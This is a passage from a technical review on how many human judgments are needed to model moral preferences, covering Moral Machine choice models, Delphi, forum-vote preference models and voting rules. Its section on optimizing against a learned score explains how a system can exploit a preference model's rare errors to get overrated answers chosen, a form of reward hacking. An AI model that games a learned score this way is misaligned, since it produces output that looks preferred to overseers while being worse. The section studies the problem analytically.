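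*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) models individuals but uses only those with 100 to 500 responses, after screening out bots. With one weight for each of 20 character types, each person has at least five answers per weight. The resulting sample is less typical, since someone with 100 responses has gone through nearly eight sessions of fatal crashes and may not think like a visitor who left after one.

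### Simulated voters with known weights

Most published learning curves for structured moral dilemmas date from 2017 to 2020. Newer work tends to use all the available data or a fixed cut-off. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far language models' preferences are from people's average preferences, not how accuracy grows with the number of judgments. The curves' age matters little for choice models, which researchers still fit in much the same way, but better training methods may have reduced the amount of data neural networks need.

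The oldest of these curves comes from Noothigattu and colleagues, who simulated it because nobody knows the true weights of real voters. They gave each of 20 simulated voters ten weights, scattered around a shared average, and had the voters compare random pairs of options, with some noise in their answers. They then fitted a model to each voter's answers. To test the models, they put five new options to a vote, once with the true weights and once with the fitted ones, and counted how often the same option won. Each result is an average over 50 runs with 100 votes each.

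| Simulated setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These percentages measure agreement between two sets of models, so they aren't comparable with individual accuracy on real judgments. Random guessing would score 20 percent with five options, compared with 50 percent with two.

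The results fit the theory reasonably well. In the first row, the shortfall from 100 percent drops from 15.7 to 7.6 points, a factor of 2.1, compared with the 1.8 predicted by the square-root rule. Doubling the number of features makes the shortfall about 1.6 times as large, compared with a predicted 1.4.

The row with 40 voters is the most useful for planning, because it shows that errors in the individual models partly cancel out in the vote, so fairly poor models of the voters can still produce a good collective decision. With 600, 1,200, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons in total, the shortfall is 15.7, 10.7, 7.6 and 5.1 points. The total seems to matter much more than how the comparisons are divided among voters.

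It is less clear whether averaging across voters makes the Moral Machine system accurate with 14 comparisons per voter. Averaging removes errors that point in random directions. But when the model fits a voter's answers perfectly, it can give that voter very large weights, and the voter then influences the average more than others do. The simulated voters also follow a weighted sum exactly, apart from noise. The vote includes only the voters who answered, so a project that wants to represent a larger public has to add the error from sampling people.

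### Learning from other respondents

A hierarchical model uses other people's answers to fill in what one person's answers leave open. In 2018, Kim and colleagues measured how much this helps as the group grows. They sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from ten thousand Moral Machine visitors who had completed a session. The researchers trained the models on eight judgments per person, or between 32 and 1,024 per group, and measured individual accuracy on the same people's remaining five answers.

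The hierarchical model improved throughout this range, up to the largest groups, so the experiment doesn't show where its accuracy levels off. The two models with one set of weights for everybody also improved throughout the range.

Accuracy estimates are less reliable for small groups than for large ones. Four people provide only 20 test judgments, so if the true accuracy is 75 percent, the estimate from a single sample has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. With 128 people, the standard error is below 2 points. Small differences between models in the smallest groups could easily be due to chance.

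Wiedeman and colleagues extended the range in 2020, but with simulated respondents. They trained a neural network on eight answers each from 25, 50, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 people, or 200 to 16,000 judgments in total, and tested it on five answers each from 1,000 other people. Individual accuracy generally rose with the size of the training set, although in some of the simulated populations it was slightly lower at 1,000 people than at 500. This dip may well be chance, since accuracy measured on 5,000 judgments has a standard error of about 0.6 points and the outcome of training also varies.

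In a simulation, researchers can also compute the ceiling on accuracy directly by predicting each answer from the respondent's true weights. Even these predictions were often wrong when the simulated people answered with noise, so Wiedeman and colleagues repeated the tests with simulated people who always chose the option with the higher utility. This raised the ceiling to 100 percent and made most differences between populations larger.

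The researchers also tried adjusting the trained network to each person with eight of that person's own answers, but they dropped this step because it made no significant difference. The network therefore outperformed the hierarchical model on skewed populations using only the group's pattern. The hierarchical model had an unusual advantage, because it was given the true group average and spread. It didn't have to estimate them, so more respondents wouldn't have improved its results.

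### When a neural network overtakes a choice model

The best evidence on real judgments comes from two 2019 papers by Agrawal and colleagues. They drew subsets of many sizes from the Moral Machine data and trained each model on 80 percent of a subset. In the later paper, they drew five samples at each size. Both papers report individual accuracy.

The choice models did very well with as few judgments as a large laboratory experiment would provide, and hardly improved with more. The neural network did poorly on small samples but kept improving as the number of judgments grew. Agrawal and colleagues report in their earlier paper that it levelled off above 100,000 judgments and outperformed the choice models from there on. A psychologist with a few thousand judgments would have concluded that the choice model was better, which was correct for a sample of that size.

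Statisticians explain such crossovers in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains with unlimited data because the model has the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the model to one particular sample. A model with 22 weights has little variance after training on a thousand judgments, but more data won't remove its bias. A network with about 3,500 adjustable numbers has much less bias but far more variance.

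The formula d/(2n) gives a rough estimate of where the two should cross. Agrawal and colleagues report a score called AIC, which combines a model's log loss with a penalty for its size. With millions of judgments the penalty almost disappears, and half the AIC per judgment is the log loss: 0.526 for the 22-weight model and 0.4995 for the network. The simple model's extra bias is therefore about 0.0265. Adding the variance gives these totals, measured from the network's own limit:

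| Training judgments | 22-weight model | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.175 |
| 66,000 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.027 | 0.002 |

The lines cross at about 66,000 training judgments, which corresponds to a dataset of about 82,000 with a fifth held out. This is close to the observed figure, partly by luck. The formula works badly for networks because many of their parameters have little effect and training often stops before the fit is perfect. At 10,000 judgments, the network has fewer than three judgments per parameter, so the first row shows only that the network should do much worse.

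The crossover also depends on how good the simple model is. After Agrawal and colleagues added six contrasts between groups, such as people against animals, the simple model's bias fell to about 0.011. By the same calculation, the crossover is then at about 158,000 training judgments. Their final interpretable model had the same AIC as the network to three decimals, so the network would have no advantage with any number of training judgments.

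Better features also help the network, but only when data are scarce. When Agrawal and colleagues added the six contrasts as inputs, the network outperformed the original on small datasets. On large ones the two performed practically identically, which suggests that the original network had learned the contrasts from the data. A researcher who already knows what people care about can thus need far fewer judgments by building that knowledge into the model.

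There is no general number of judgments at which networks become worthwhile. In Wiedeman and colleagues' simulations, which used at most 16,000 judgments, a network was more accurate than a hierarchical model. But the simulated people judged by adding up weighted features, so there were no complicated rules for the network to learn, and the hierarchical model assumed the wrong distribution of weights.

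### More people or more questions

A project with a budget for a thousand judgments could ask a thousand people one question each or ten people a hundred questions each. The better choice depends on whether the goal is to estimate the group's average view or each participant's own.

In an invented example, people's weights for some feature typically differ from the group's average by 0.3. A single answer measures a person's weight with an error of about 2, and the error falls with the square root of the number of answers. With N people and q questions each, the error in the group's average is:

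√((0.3² + 2²/q) / N)

Combining each person's answers with the group's distribution, as a hierarchical model does, gives the error in the last column.

| People × questions each | Error in the group's average | Error in a participant's own weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Adding people always improves the estimate of the group's average at least slightly, because each new person also reduces the error from who happens to be in the sample. However, asking each person one question instead of ten makes only a small difference, and recruiting people costs money. If finding and instructing one person costs as much as ten questions, the cheapest design in this example asks each person about 21 questions.

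Models of individuals need many answers per person. Eight answers would reduce the uncertainty about someone's weight by only about 8 percent compared with knowing the group's distribution alone. This may be why eight answers didn't noticeably improve Wiedeman and colleagues' network. The need for many answers is also consistent with WeBuildAI's 90 percent accuracy, which came from models of people who had often answered as many as 100 comparisons.

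The calculation assumes that people's views don't change during the survey. Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents who changed how much weight they gave each feature after 10, 20 or 30 of 50 comparisons. Some kept only the feature that had mattered most, others took up additional features, and others switched to entirely new weights. Accuracy dropped when the weights changed, because the model was still fitting answers that no longer reflected the respondent's views, and then recovered slowly.

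Choosing questions actively made this worse in some cases. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. With five features, one of the methods usually recovered within 20 comparisons. That method could beat random questions after as few as 20 comparisons if respondents had fixed weights and made mistakes only on close calls, but active selection had hardly any advantage if their weights varied from question to question.

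A long survey therefore has a drawback that the square-root rule doesn't account for. Repeating a few early questions near the end would at least show whether the respondent's answers have changed.

### Planning a study from a pilot

Suppose a team runs a pilot study in which its model reaches an individual accuracy of 70 percent when trained on 1,000 judgments, 73 percent on 4,000 and 74.5 percent on 16,000. The team wants to know how many judgments it would take to reach 75.5 percent.

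The first fourfold increase adds 3 points and the next adds 1.5. If the gains keep halving, the following increases add 0.75, 0.375 and so on, which come to 1.5 points altogether. The limit is therefore 76 percent, and the remaining gaps are 6, 3 and 1.5 points. In a formula:

accuracy = 76 − 6 × √(1,000 / n)

A target of 75.5 percent is 0.5 points below the limit, which is a twelfth of the gap at 1,000 judgments. Because the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, the team needs 12² = 144 times as many, or 144,000. Small improvements require far more judgments near the limit, so reaching 75 percent would take 36,000, but reaching 75.9 percent would take 3.6 million.

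The estimate is also sensitive to ordinary chance error. With a test set of 20,000 judgments, an accuracy of 74.5 percent has a standard error of 0.3 points. If the third result had been one standard error higher, at 74.8 percent, the same method would give a limit of 77.5 percent, and 36,000 judgments would be enough to reach the target. If it had been one standard error lower, at 74.2 percent, the limit would be 75 percent, and no amount of data would be enough.

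The team can reduce this risk by drawing several training samples of each size, as Agrawal and colleagues did, and testing every resulting model on the same large set of held-out judgments. It should also add intermediate sizes and check whether a curve fitted to the smaller sizes correctly predicts the accuracy at 16,000. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its prediction at 144,000.

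Extrapolating from even a precise curve can mislead if anything besides the number of judgments changes. A pilot may recruit enthusiastic volunteers, while the full study has to pay people who click faster. The shape of the curve may change too. With each fourfold increase in judgments, a correctly specified choice model should close three quarters of the gap to its maximum accuracy. A gap that only halves suggests a more flexible model that is still learning new patterns, and that learning may continue at the same rate or stop. After a pilot of 16,000 judgments, the team could also reject a network that would have become more accurate than the choice model at 100,000.

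### A model's limit and the data's ceiling

The 76 percent in the example is the limit of one model with one set of features, not a measure of how predictable the respondents are. On the Moral Machine data, the character-only model levelled off at 71.9 percent, but adding two moral rules raised accuracy by 3.7 points.

The neural network's 76.8 percent may not be the highest achievable accuracy either. In *ConjointNet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used almost exactly the same 15.2 million judgments. Their network first learns to compress and reconstruct descriptions of dilemmas, without using the answers, and then learns to predict the choices. It reached an individual accuracy of 78.9 percent, versus 71.9 percent for their linear model. They argue that training on unanswered dilemmas reduces the number of answers needed from each respondent, which would make the method attractive for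 small studies. But they report its accuracy only on the full dataset, so testing this claim would still require a learning curve.

Part of the two-point lead of Zhang and colleagues' network over Agrawal and colleagues' may come from an easier test. Zhang and colleagues say only that they used roughly 70 percent of the data for training and 30 percent for testing. If they split individual judgments rather than whole dilemmas, a flexible network could partly memorize how people answered the more common dilemmas. A linear model can't do this. That would explain why the two teams' linear models scored exactly the same while Zhang and colleagues' network scored higher.

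A team whose accuracy has stopped rising with more data should therefore compare it with a ceiling estimated from repeated answers before buying more. If accuracy is far below that ceiling, a better model will probably help more than another hundred thousand judgments.

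## Language models trained on written judgments and votes

The choice models and networks described so far receive a dilemma as a list of numbers, so a researcher has to decide beforehand what could matter. Mowing a lawn at night is rude if the neighbours are asleep but harmless if there are no neighbours, and a feature list omits neighbours unless someone thought to include them. A language model takes the case as ordinary text. It also starts with some knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict words in a huge collection of writing. Developers can then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as moral judgments.

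Pretraining should reduce the number of judgments a project needs. A linear choice model has no information about infants until its training data includes choices between infants and others. A pretrained model already represents infants, lawns and neighbours in some form, and only has to learn how people judge what happens to them.

The drawback of using text is that features other than its moral content, such as length, tone and stock phrases, may predict the label. Suppose people approved of 95 percent of the acts in the training data whose description includes the words "to save". A model can get 95 percent of those cases right by predicting approval from those two words alone. Held-out cases that the same people wrote in the same way won't expose the shortcut, because it works on them too.

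### Delphi's training data

Delphi, the best-known system of this kind, predicts how people would judge an everyday act described in a few words. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues put it online in October 2021 and described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They published the final account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Delphi rates "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. The last two descriptions differ by one word, so the model isn't simply reacting to the mention of a child.

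Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments that Jiang and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, a collection of crowd workers' rules of thumb about everyday situations. Another 144,000 come from Moral Stories, a set of short narratives that each include a moral and an immoral action. Social Bias Frames, which labels offensive social media posts, contributes 28,000, and ETHICS, which contains clear-cut cases, contributes 21,000.

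The researchers made many of these examples by rewriting others. A program turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the statement that it is rude to do so, and the researchers trained Delphi to agree with the first and disagree with the second. Other variants were phrased as questions or had different punctuation. Training on these variants should make the model less sensitive to wording, but all variants of a rule express the same person's opinion. The 1.7 million examples are therefore weaker evidence of what people think than 1.7 million separate judgments would be.

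Most of the crowd workers were educated white Americans. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) also traced the situations in every source dataset at least partly to Reddit. Three of the datasets draw heavily on "Am I the Asshole", a forum where people describe a conflict they were in and ask who was at fault.

One of those three is Scruples, which Lourie and colleagues published in 2021. It contains anecdotes from the forum and short dilemmas in which crowd workers picked the less ethical of two actions. Lourie and colleagues also estimated the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting such judgments, an early attempt to do this for moral cases in free text.

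### What Delphi's 92.8 percent measures

Jiang and colleagues started from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used UNICORN, a version with extra training on common-sense questions, because moral judgments often depend on facts. For example, whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin depends on what electricity does. They then trained it on the Norm Bank for 72 hours, making about four passes through the data. The resulting model, Delphi, gives each act a class (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

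Three crowd workers read the phrase Delphi gave for each of 1,000 held-out examples and decided whether it was plausible. A majority found it plausible for 92.8 percent of the examples. This figure measures how often raters approved an answer they had already been shown, so it is neither individual accuracy nor majority accuracy. If people split evenly over whether an act is rude, the same rater may find both "it's rude" and "it's okay" plausible, and either answer would then count as correct.

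GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2 percent without examples in its instructions and 82.8 percent with some. A handful of examples can't teach a model much about morality, so some of GPT-3's errors without them probably came from the form of its answers. GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without examples. These models are old, and their scores don't show how current ones would do.

### How many judgments Delphi needed

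Delphi reached an accuracy of 86.9 percent with 0.1 percent of the training data (at most 1,700 examples) and 93.2 percent with all of it. A thousand times more data therefore roughly halved the error rate, from 13.1 to 6.8 percent. These figures seem to come from automatic scoring against the recorded labels, which would explain why the 93.2 percent differs slightly from the raters' 92.8 percent.

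On the Moral Machine, Agrawal and colleagues' neural network needed about 100,000 judgments to overtake a model with 22 weights. The two tasks are very different, and the Norm Bank has many easy questions, such as whether it's good to help a friend. But Delphi's early success is what one would expect if pretraining and the common-sense questions had already taught it most of what it needed. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy improved steadily as they added data, so the remaining examples were still useful, though each one helped very little.

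Accuracy also depended on the kind of example. The researchers trained one version only on simple acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included acts with circumstances, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture was one-seventh the size but gave an accuracy of 89.7 percent, against 87.1 percent for the simple acts. A team with a fixed budget would do better to buy judgments of acts in varied circumstances than a larger number of judgments of simple acts.

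Delphi's training also reduced the number of examples needed for related tasks, which suggests that moral judgments can serve as a kind of pretraining. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from a collection of hate speech, Delphi recognized hate speech better than the same base models without the Norm Bank, by 4 to 6 points depending on the collection.

### Where Delphi fails

Visitors to Delphi's public website soon found answers that its accuracy figures would not have led them to expect. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, people easily got Delphi to make racist and sexist statements and even to approve of genocide. Within days, the site carried a disclaimer. Delphi also called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion.

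Jiang and colleagues report similar failures. Their example, which humans rarely get wrong, is "performing genocide if it creates jobs". A model that has learned that a good purpose can excuse an act, such as killing a bear to save a child, also has to weigh the purpose against the act. Delphi often does this acceptably in ordinary cases, but the Norm Bank contains few acts as extreme as genocide.

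To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly disagreed with 1.3 percent of them. The error rate was zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation and 6.1 percent for groups defined by wealth and class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the original errors may therefore reflect what Delphi had learned about the world, in which poor people often can't exercise their rights. This doesn't explain the remaining errors, which concerned homeless people and North Koreans, among others.

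The researchers tried two remedies. For the first, they selected about 78,000 questions that visitors had asked the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had crowd workers correct Delphi's answers. This produced 200,000 new examples, which enlarged the Norm Bank by about 12 percent. A model trained on the enlarged set disagreed with only 0.7 percent of the rights statements, or 0.1 percent when they were worded with "should". It took far less data to nearly halve these errors than to halve the errors on the Norm Bank, because the new examples concerned the cases that Delphi got wrong.

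The second remedy adds explicit rules. Delphi's answer to "mass genocide for greater good" is neutral, so a program also collects its answers to paraphrases of the question and to its parts, "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". It adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill", which the researchers took from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Because some of these verdicts contradict each other, the program gives each a weight and searches for the set without contradictions that has the greatest total weight. The majority verdict in that set becomes the final answer, which here is negative. This method raised accuracy by 3.7 points on a collection of difficult questions from the website but lowered it by 2.0 points on ordinary Norm Bank questions.

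Neither remedy addresses the narrow range of people who provided the data. For example, Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

### Whether any accuracy would be enough

Talat and colleagues argue that the task is misconceived and call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi rates drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is medical advice rather than a moral judgment. Its judgments against pregnant women and Mormons drinking coffee mix health with religion. Short texts can also be ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger may be the weapon or belong to the victim. People may also choose differently when they read about a dilemma than when they face it in virtual reality, as a 2016 experiment found.

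Talat and colleagues' main objection would remain even if the data were perfect. A model like Delphi can at best reproduce the answers of a particular population at a particular time, which would make it a tool for describing opinion, like a survey. But Delphi answers "it's wrong", not "most of these crowd workers would call it wrong". Talat and colleagues conclude that it makes moral judgments, whatever its makers intended. They add that people work out their ethics through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions can't replace, and that nobody can hold a model responsible for its answers.

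In their final paper, Jiang and colleagues respond to several of these points. To address the mixing of morality with health and manners, they cite work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. They present the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, which they don't necessarily endorse, and state that Delphi isn't ready to guide anybody's decisions. They also concede that crowds share prejudices. Their proposed remedy comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who first suggested looking for patterns in people's judgments of particular cases and later held that principles of justice must correct those judgments.

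The reply about norms is reasonable for a project that wants to predict how people react in daily life. But it changes what the accuracy means, since a model could do very well on manners and badly on the rarer questions where somebody could be seriously harmed. The disclaimer is weaker. Rewording the output as "about 80 percent of American crowd workers would call this rude" would answer much of the objection to its form and show readers when people are divided, but it would not settle what anyone should do with the prediction.

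### Fifteen million votes

The Norm Bank is large for a set of moral judgments, but people cast far more votes on internet forums. Developers use such votes, along with direct comparisons, to train preference models, also called reward models. These are language models trained to give higher scores to the texts people preferred. The score serves as an option's utility, and the usual logistic formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one text to the other.

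In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how such models improve with more data. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they drew two answers at random and counted the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. The voters may never have weighed the two answers against each other, unlike participants in the Moral Machine, who compared two options directly. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once.

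Few of these votes are moral judgments. People on StackExchange mostly vote on whether an answer about a topic such as programming is correct and clear. In a preliminary test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of StackExchange correctly predicted 62.8 percent of people's choices between chatbot answers, and one trained only on the mathematics board predicted 62.9 percent. What carries over from mathematics to general conversation is very unlikely to be a view about right and wrong. WorldPM is therefore evidence about how preference models learn, and applies to moral judgments only by analogy.

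Wang and colleagues measured log loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the preferred answer. How it changed with more training pairs depended on the kind of test:

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting answers with planted errors, or off the topic | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Spotting the correct answer in mathematics, coding and science | No improvement on any test | Falls slightly on some, rises on harder ones | Loss falls throughout |
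| Matching the choices of people or of GPT-4 | No trend | No trend | No trend |

The tests in the bottom row matter most here because, like moral judgments, they have no answer key. The loss on these tests soon levelled off or rose as training continued.

Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Early in training, the models learned from the 15 million votes to favor longer answers, which voters prefer more often than not. Almost from the start, a model identified the preferred answer 82 percent of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57 percent of the time when it was the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose slowly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The models also relied on length more than the voters did, but more data and more parameters both reduced this. In this case, at least, the models learned wording first and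 content later, but it took millions of examples.

The people and the AI judges in the subjective tests may like long, heavily formatted answers too. If so, a model that becomes less biased towards length will agree with them less often, and its loss will rise even if it judges content better. To check this, Wang and colleagues added length and formatting to each model's score before measuring the loss. The largest model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on most of the subjective tests. But more training data still didn't improve the results, and Wang and colleagues say they can't explain why.

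Disagreement between people puts a lower limit on the loss, which could explain why the loss would level off but not why it rises. The models must therefore also be learning something from StackExchange that doesn't hold for the people in these tests.

Forum votes were more useful as preparation for training on direct comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the largest model, one with the forum training and one without, on three sets of direct comparisons. The table shows how often each version then predicted people's choices between chatbot answers, after the correction for style.

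| Direct comparisons | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| About 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| About 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The votes helped less when there were more direct comparisons. Training on 15 million votes plus 7,000 comparisons predicted people's choices less accurately than training on 800,000 comparisons alone. The three sets differ in more than size, so these results don't isolate the effect of the amount of data, but they suggest that a large collection of votes on one question is a poor substitute for judgments on the question of interest.

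### When a system optimizes the score

Developers usually train a preference model so that its predictions can help another system produce texts that score highly. The simplest method is best-of-N, in which the system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Jiang and colleagues similarly used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for short stories.

Optimizing against a preference model can expose errors that barely affect its accuracy on held-out pairs. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that makes the model score it far too highly. Only 0.2 percent of random pairs would include such an answer, so getting all of those pairs wrong would lower the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a system writes a thousand answers and keeps the one the model scores highest, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one contains the trick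 and is chosen, and with 8,000 answers this is almost certain.

Ordinary errors produce a milder version of the same effect. The highest-scoring of many answers is usually both good and overrated by the model. The more answers the system can choose from, the more the overrating contributes to the top score. Visitors to Delphi's website did this kind of search by hand. They asked millions of questions and shared the worst answers, so the answers that spread on social media were very different from a random sample of 1,000.

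Gao and colleagues (2023) found that as a system optimizes harder against a learned score, the true quality of its answers first rises and then falls. More training data should let the system optimize further before quality starts to fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias worked out how much further in their 2026 paper, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

Their theory treats the problem as choosing the best of many random numbers. With M comparisons, a preference model learns something about at most 2M answers, of which some share p is relevant to a new question. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. The gain from having more answers to choose from therefore grows very slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain in true quality can't exceed:

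σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, and K measures how far the optimized system departs from the original one. For best-of-N, K is conventionally ln N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows with the logarithm of N, the number of answers. The formula contains a minimum because either the search or the data can be the limiting factor. If K is much larger than the logarithm in the formula, the system is searching more than its data can support.

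To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues trained small preference models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They had each model choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and recorded the highest true quality it reached for any number of answers. The best achievable gain in true quality grew about as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve had an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.803 for growth proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons and 0.571 for growth proportional to the number itself.

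A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. When the researchers added random noise to the labels, it fitted the smallest model's results slightly better than the square root of the logarithm did. The two curves are nearly the same over this range but diverge beyond it. To repeat the improvement it got by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a team would need 150 million comparisons if the plain logarithm is right, and about 1.2 billion if the square root is. Tests on larger models without noise favoured the square root, but it would be unwise to plan a budget around either number.

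A preference model with 70 billion parameters, rather than people, supplied the labels in this experiment, and its score also counted as the true quality. The result therefore shows how well one model can stand in for another, as Noothigattu and colleagues' 98.2 percent did. Real people contradict themselves and each other in ways that are harder to handle than random noise, and a single score can't represent groups that disagree. The main lesson should still apply to moral judgments, because it depends on the arithmetic of choosing the best of many options. Anyone who plans to act on a learned moral score needs to have people judge the options that the system actually picks.

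### Larger models without more judgments

WorldPM's models improved with both size and data, and the two effects are easy to confuse. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) looks almost entirely at size, comparing 75 versions of language models with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters. The study didn't train any of them on Moral Machine data. It described thousands of car dilemmas to each model in words, asked it to choose, and calculated how strongly its choices depended on nine factors, such as age and species. It then measured the distance between these nine numbers and the average human preferences from the original experiment.

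Larger models made judgments closer to people's. The distance was roughly proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a tenfold increase in size reduced it by about 21 percent. Over the whole range of sizes, the distance would fall by a little more than half. Size explained only about half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50). Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, and this difference was greatest among small models.

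Larger models have usually read more text, so the study can't fully isolate the effect of size. Some of that text may have included Moral Machine scenarios or discussions of the results, but most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check. The developers also tuned many of these models on people's preferences about other things. The study therefore shows that a model can come closer to average moral preferences without any new judgments about car crashes, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

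The distance also penalizes decisiveness. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, found that GPT-4 spared humans over pets almost without exception. Its preference strength was above 0.9, compared with a human average of 0.6. But a model with perfect majority accuracy would show the same pattern, because it would never give the minority's answer.

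bin Ahmad and Takemoto also found that updates to a model didn't reliably bring it closer to people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer than its predecessor, for example, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further away. A team that relies on a commercial model for moral predictions would have to measure its accuracy again after every update.

### Changing the circumstances

A model that agrees with people on a fixed set of cases may not change its answers when people would change theirs. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering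 vividly, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

They gave the dilemmas to 22 language models. Each model answered every version 60 times, with the question phrased in three ways and the options in both orders, to average out the effects of phrasing and order. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

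A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size. People reacted most to personal relationships (12 points), then to suffering (11) and least to explicit consequences (8), whereas most of the models reacted most to the consequences. The order among people is uncertain because the survey covered so few dilemmas, and the comparison between individual models is also rough. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35 percent of the original dilemmas, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4o mini, but its shifts followed people's more closely than GPT-4o mini's did on two of the three variations.

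Delphi had a related weakness, even though it learned directly from people's judgments. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added circumstances to simple acts. Delphi's answers always shifted in the same direction as people's, but by the same amount only 74.5 percent of the time. Finding this kind of error requires people's answers to pairs of cases that differ in a single circumstance, so a dataset with one judgment per situation isn't enough.

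## Combining many people's preferences into one decision

Respondents' preferences can conflict even when each person's model is accurate, but a self-driving car can do only one thing. Someone has to choose a rule for combining the preferences into one decision, and different rules can give opposite decisions from the same models.

### Averaging the weights

Noothigattu and colleagues take the simplest approach. If β₁ to β_N are the lists of weights for N voters, their summary model has the weights

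β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

The car multiplies each option's features by these weights, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Because utilities are weighted sums, this total equals the average of every voter's utility for the option. If three voters give a child weights of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the summary weight is their average, 0.8.

The researchers would have preferred a summary model that reproduces the voters' rankings of the options, but they found no straightforward way to calculate one, so they matched utilities instead. They proved that the averaged weights bring the summary model's utility for each option as close as possible to the average of the voters' utilities. But this doesn't guarantee that the summary model picks the option that would win a vote.

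To see how often the two differ, they simulated voters with known weights and held a Borda count, in which each voter gives 4 points to their favourite of five options, 3 to the next and so on down to 0. As the number of voters grew, the averaged model's agreement with the winner rose to 93.9 percent with five options and 96.2 percent with three. Averaging alone therefore changed about 6 percent of the five-option decisions, even though the simulation used the voters' true weights.

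### Why the voting rules agree

Different voting rules can easily produce different winners in a real population. Suppose 40 voters rank three options A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. A wins under plurality, which counts only first places. B wins under the Borda count, with 125 points against 95 for C and 80 for A. B also wins under the Copeland rule, which counts how many other options each option beats in head-to-head majority votes.

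Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this choice of rule makes no difference to their summary model. Their theorem covers every rule with three properties:

- **Anonymous:** it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- **Neutral:** the rule treats all options alike, so exchanging two options in every ranking exchanges them in the result.
- **Monotonic:** moving a winning option up in some rankings can't make it lose, or turn a losing option into a winner.

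Most common rules have all three. Let μ(x) be the summary model's utility for option x, S the set of available options, and Π(S) the share of voters that the summary model predicts for each ranking of S. Let f(Π(S)) be the winner under rule f, or the winners if there is a tie. The theorem is:

if μ(a) ≥ μ(x) for every x in S, then a is in f(Π(S))

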